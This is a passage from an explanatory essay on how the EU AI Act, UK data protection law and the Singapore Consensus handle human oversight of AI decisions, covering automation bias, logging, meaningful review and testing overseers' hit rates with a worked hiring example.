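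The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak because people who know about the bias still accept wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses so much on providers that it does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias.

Deployers' duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, and more of them concern what people do.

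| Provision | Who must act | Duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Make automatic logging possible | What is possible |
| Article 14(4) | Provider | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | What is possible |
| Article 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to the provider's instructions | What people do |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Who is in charge |
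| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, suspend use if it presents certain risks | What people do |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | What is possible later |

A deployer could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority who then approves every output. The monitoring duty makes this harder to defend, but it sets no minimum number of outputs to check or share of errors to catch. The provider's instructions could fill part of this gap. If they require a person to review every rejected job application, the deployer has to make sure that happens.

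The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. The log must identify the people who checked the match, but this doesn't prove that they checked it carefully.

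None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for some systems already in use, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

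### When is a person's involvement "meaningful"?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. This gives organizations an incentive to have an employee click "confirm" and then say that a human decided.

On paper, regulators have required more than a log of human approvals since at least 2019. That year the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarized its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, must not routinely apply it, and need the authority and competence to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that if reviewers routinely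 agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026), the reform took effect on 5 February 2026.

The ICO's current account of what this means is a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should

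- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The organization should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved, whereas the log in Article 12 mostly records what the system did. A complete list of inputs and scores doesn't show what the reviewer considered. A short note that the manager read the applicant's answers and disagreed with the score would be better evidence, although people can write such notes by rote.

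The ICO wants this involvement in every decision about a person and considers occasional spot checks insufficient. That conflicts with checking by exception. Ruth, the reviewer who caught more errors by reading only 32 flagged documents out of 1,000, would have had no part in the other 968 decisions. If each was a significant decision about a person, those 968 people received solely automated decisions. An employer may care mainly about the total number of errors, but data protection law protects each person separately, including an applicant wrongly rejected by a process that makes fewer errors overall.

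In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports evidence that employers' recruitment tools were making decisions in practice, although most employers said the tools only supported decisions because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study, the tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button.

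That manager spent the time on the "green" candidates, where a mistake was easiest to notice. An unsuitable "green" candidate will probably do badly at interview, but when a good "red" candidate is turned away, nobody learns about the error.

The ICO dealt with particular employers, so its findings don't give a national rate. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

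A solely automated decision isn't necessarily illegal in the UK. The employer can either involve a person properly in each decision or apply legal safeguards, including a way for the candidate to contest the result. Pretending that a person decided lets the employer avoid doing either. The draft guidance could still change. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final version was expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

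### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2021 that rules like these can do harm. The law lets a government use a system that makes mistakes or treats people unfairly, on condition that a person oversees it. But people can't provide the oversight the law demands, so the mistakes continue and the system looks safer than it is. Without the rule, the government might have had to fix the system or give it up. The rule also lets the government blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

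*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports, citing Green's work, that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, among others, already require human involvement in automated decisions, though less specifically than the AI Act does.

The argument depends on the claims that people can't perform the oversight and that requiring it makes bad systems more acceptable. Much of the evidence on approvals and AI drafts supports the first claim, but "can't" is too strong as a general statement. People refused about three quarters of an agent's bad requests when they saw the history behind them, and physicians halved the serious errors that transcriptionists had left in dictated notes. Oversight works in some conditions and fails badly in others, so the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* goes too far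 when it says there is no evidence that oversight works.

The second claim has less evidence behind it, but the ICO's findings are a good example. The employers said the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them because their hiring managers were involved. Because a person had clicked, candidates whom the software had in effect rejected could miss out on the safeguards they were owed.

### Could the law demand a test?

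If people can oversee some systems and not others, a law could require proof in each case. The proof would be the overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, rather than a record that a trained person was present. This is a strong reply to Green, who partly agrees with it, since he wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

EU rules already require many airport baggage screeners to retrain if they miss too many projected images of weapons. The three AI Act articles contain no similar requirement. They set no minimum hit rate and don't require deployers to measure hit rates.

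*How to Test for Compliance* explains that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover requirements such as effective human oversight. An inspector can check in a minute whether a stop button works, but testing whether a hiring manager resists bad recommendations takes a large set of applications with agreed right answers.

A draft European standard on human oversight seems to be the closest thing to a test requirement for AI. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents lists a clause on awareness of automation bias, followed by one titled "Testing for automation bias". Both clauses start on the same page as the next topic, so there is little room for a detailed test procedure. A separate part of the standard covers logging.

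Even a final standard would be voluntary. Once the EU has formally recognized it, a provider that follows it can be presumed to comply with the legal requirements for the system, such as those in Article 14. That presumption wouldn't establish that a particular deployer's staff had caught any errors.

A required test could also become a new way to hide weak oversight. If the provider chooses twenty glaring errors, nearly every overseer will pass, and the certificate will make the system look even safer than a promise of oversight would. To answer Green's objection, the rule would have to specify realistic errors, a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate, and what happens when overseers fail. The last requirement matters most, because if the deployer may carry on after overseers fail, the test only documents the problem.

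### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

International guidance also covers keeping records in more detail than using them. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

*Auditability*, one of the ten, means that authorized people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, its tool use, the results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also give users an interface for inspecting what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts based on them.

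The auditability principle doesn't require evidence that users open the interface or find errors with it. The alerts are the principle's most useful addition to a plain log, because they bring problems to someone's attention.

Two other principles deal with how people use the records. Under *legibility*, developers should make the agent's actions understandable. Under *human oversight*, Bengio and colleagues address the problem of people approving actions reflexively, mainly by reserving human decisions for risky or irreversible actions and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The principle includes no similar test for the overseer.

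They do list as a key priority research into how people use agents, how oversight changes, and which practices work in real use. But they treat whether people inspect agents' work as a research question, and don't require a deployer to show that people do so before it relies on human oversight.

### A deployer with perfect logs and no corrections

Suppose a retailer uses a high-risk AI tool to screen job applicants. Over six months the tool recommends 3,000 rejections, and the managers accept every one. The log is complete, with each application, its score, the manager's name and the time of the click, but there is no evidence that anyone rejected or corrected an output.

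The log doesn't satisfy the duty of human oversight. Once the AI Act's rules apply, it would help show that the system can record events and that the retailer keeps its logs. It wouldn't show that the managers had the necessary training, authority and support. If nobody looks at the log, it is also poor evidence that the retailer monitors the tool.

But the lack of corrections doesn't prove a breach either, because the tool may have been right every time. How suspicious it is depends on the number of wrong recommendations, *k*, and the managers' hit rate, *H*. If they catch each error independently, then

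chance of no corrections = (1 − *H*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the rejections were wrong, *k* would be 30. Managers who caught half of the errors would then have about one chance in a billion of correcting none, while managers who caught 5 percent would have about one chance in five, so a record of no corrections would be strong evidence that managers catch very little. If only 1 in 1,000 rejections were wrong, *k* would be 3, and even managers who caught half of the errors would correct none about one time in eight.

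The retailer can't calculate *k* from the log, but could estimate it by having recruiters who haven't seen the scores judge a random sample of the applications. The log can still count against the retailer. If it shows that a manager rejected forty applicants in a minute, that is good evidence that nobody read their answers.

The retailer already has a problem in the UK, because it can't show that its managers genuinely assessed the recommendations. On the ICO's view, the 3,000 rejections may well have been solely automated, which would have entitled those applicants to the safeguards.

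The retailer could test whether its managers can oversee the tool by giving them copies of old applications, including 50 that independent recruiters agree the tool wrongly rejected. If the managers catch 40 and wrongly overturn few of the sound rejections, the retailer has evidence that they can oversee the tool, but it would still need records showing that they review each real applicant. If they catch 5, more training might help, but the retailer should treat the tool as making the decisions until a new test shows that the training has worked.
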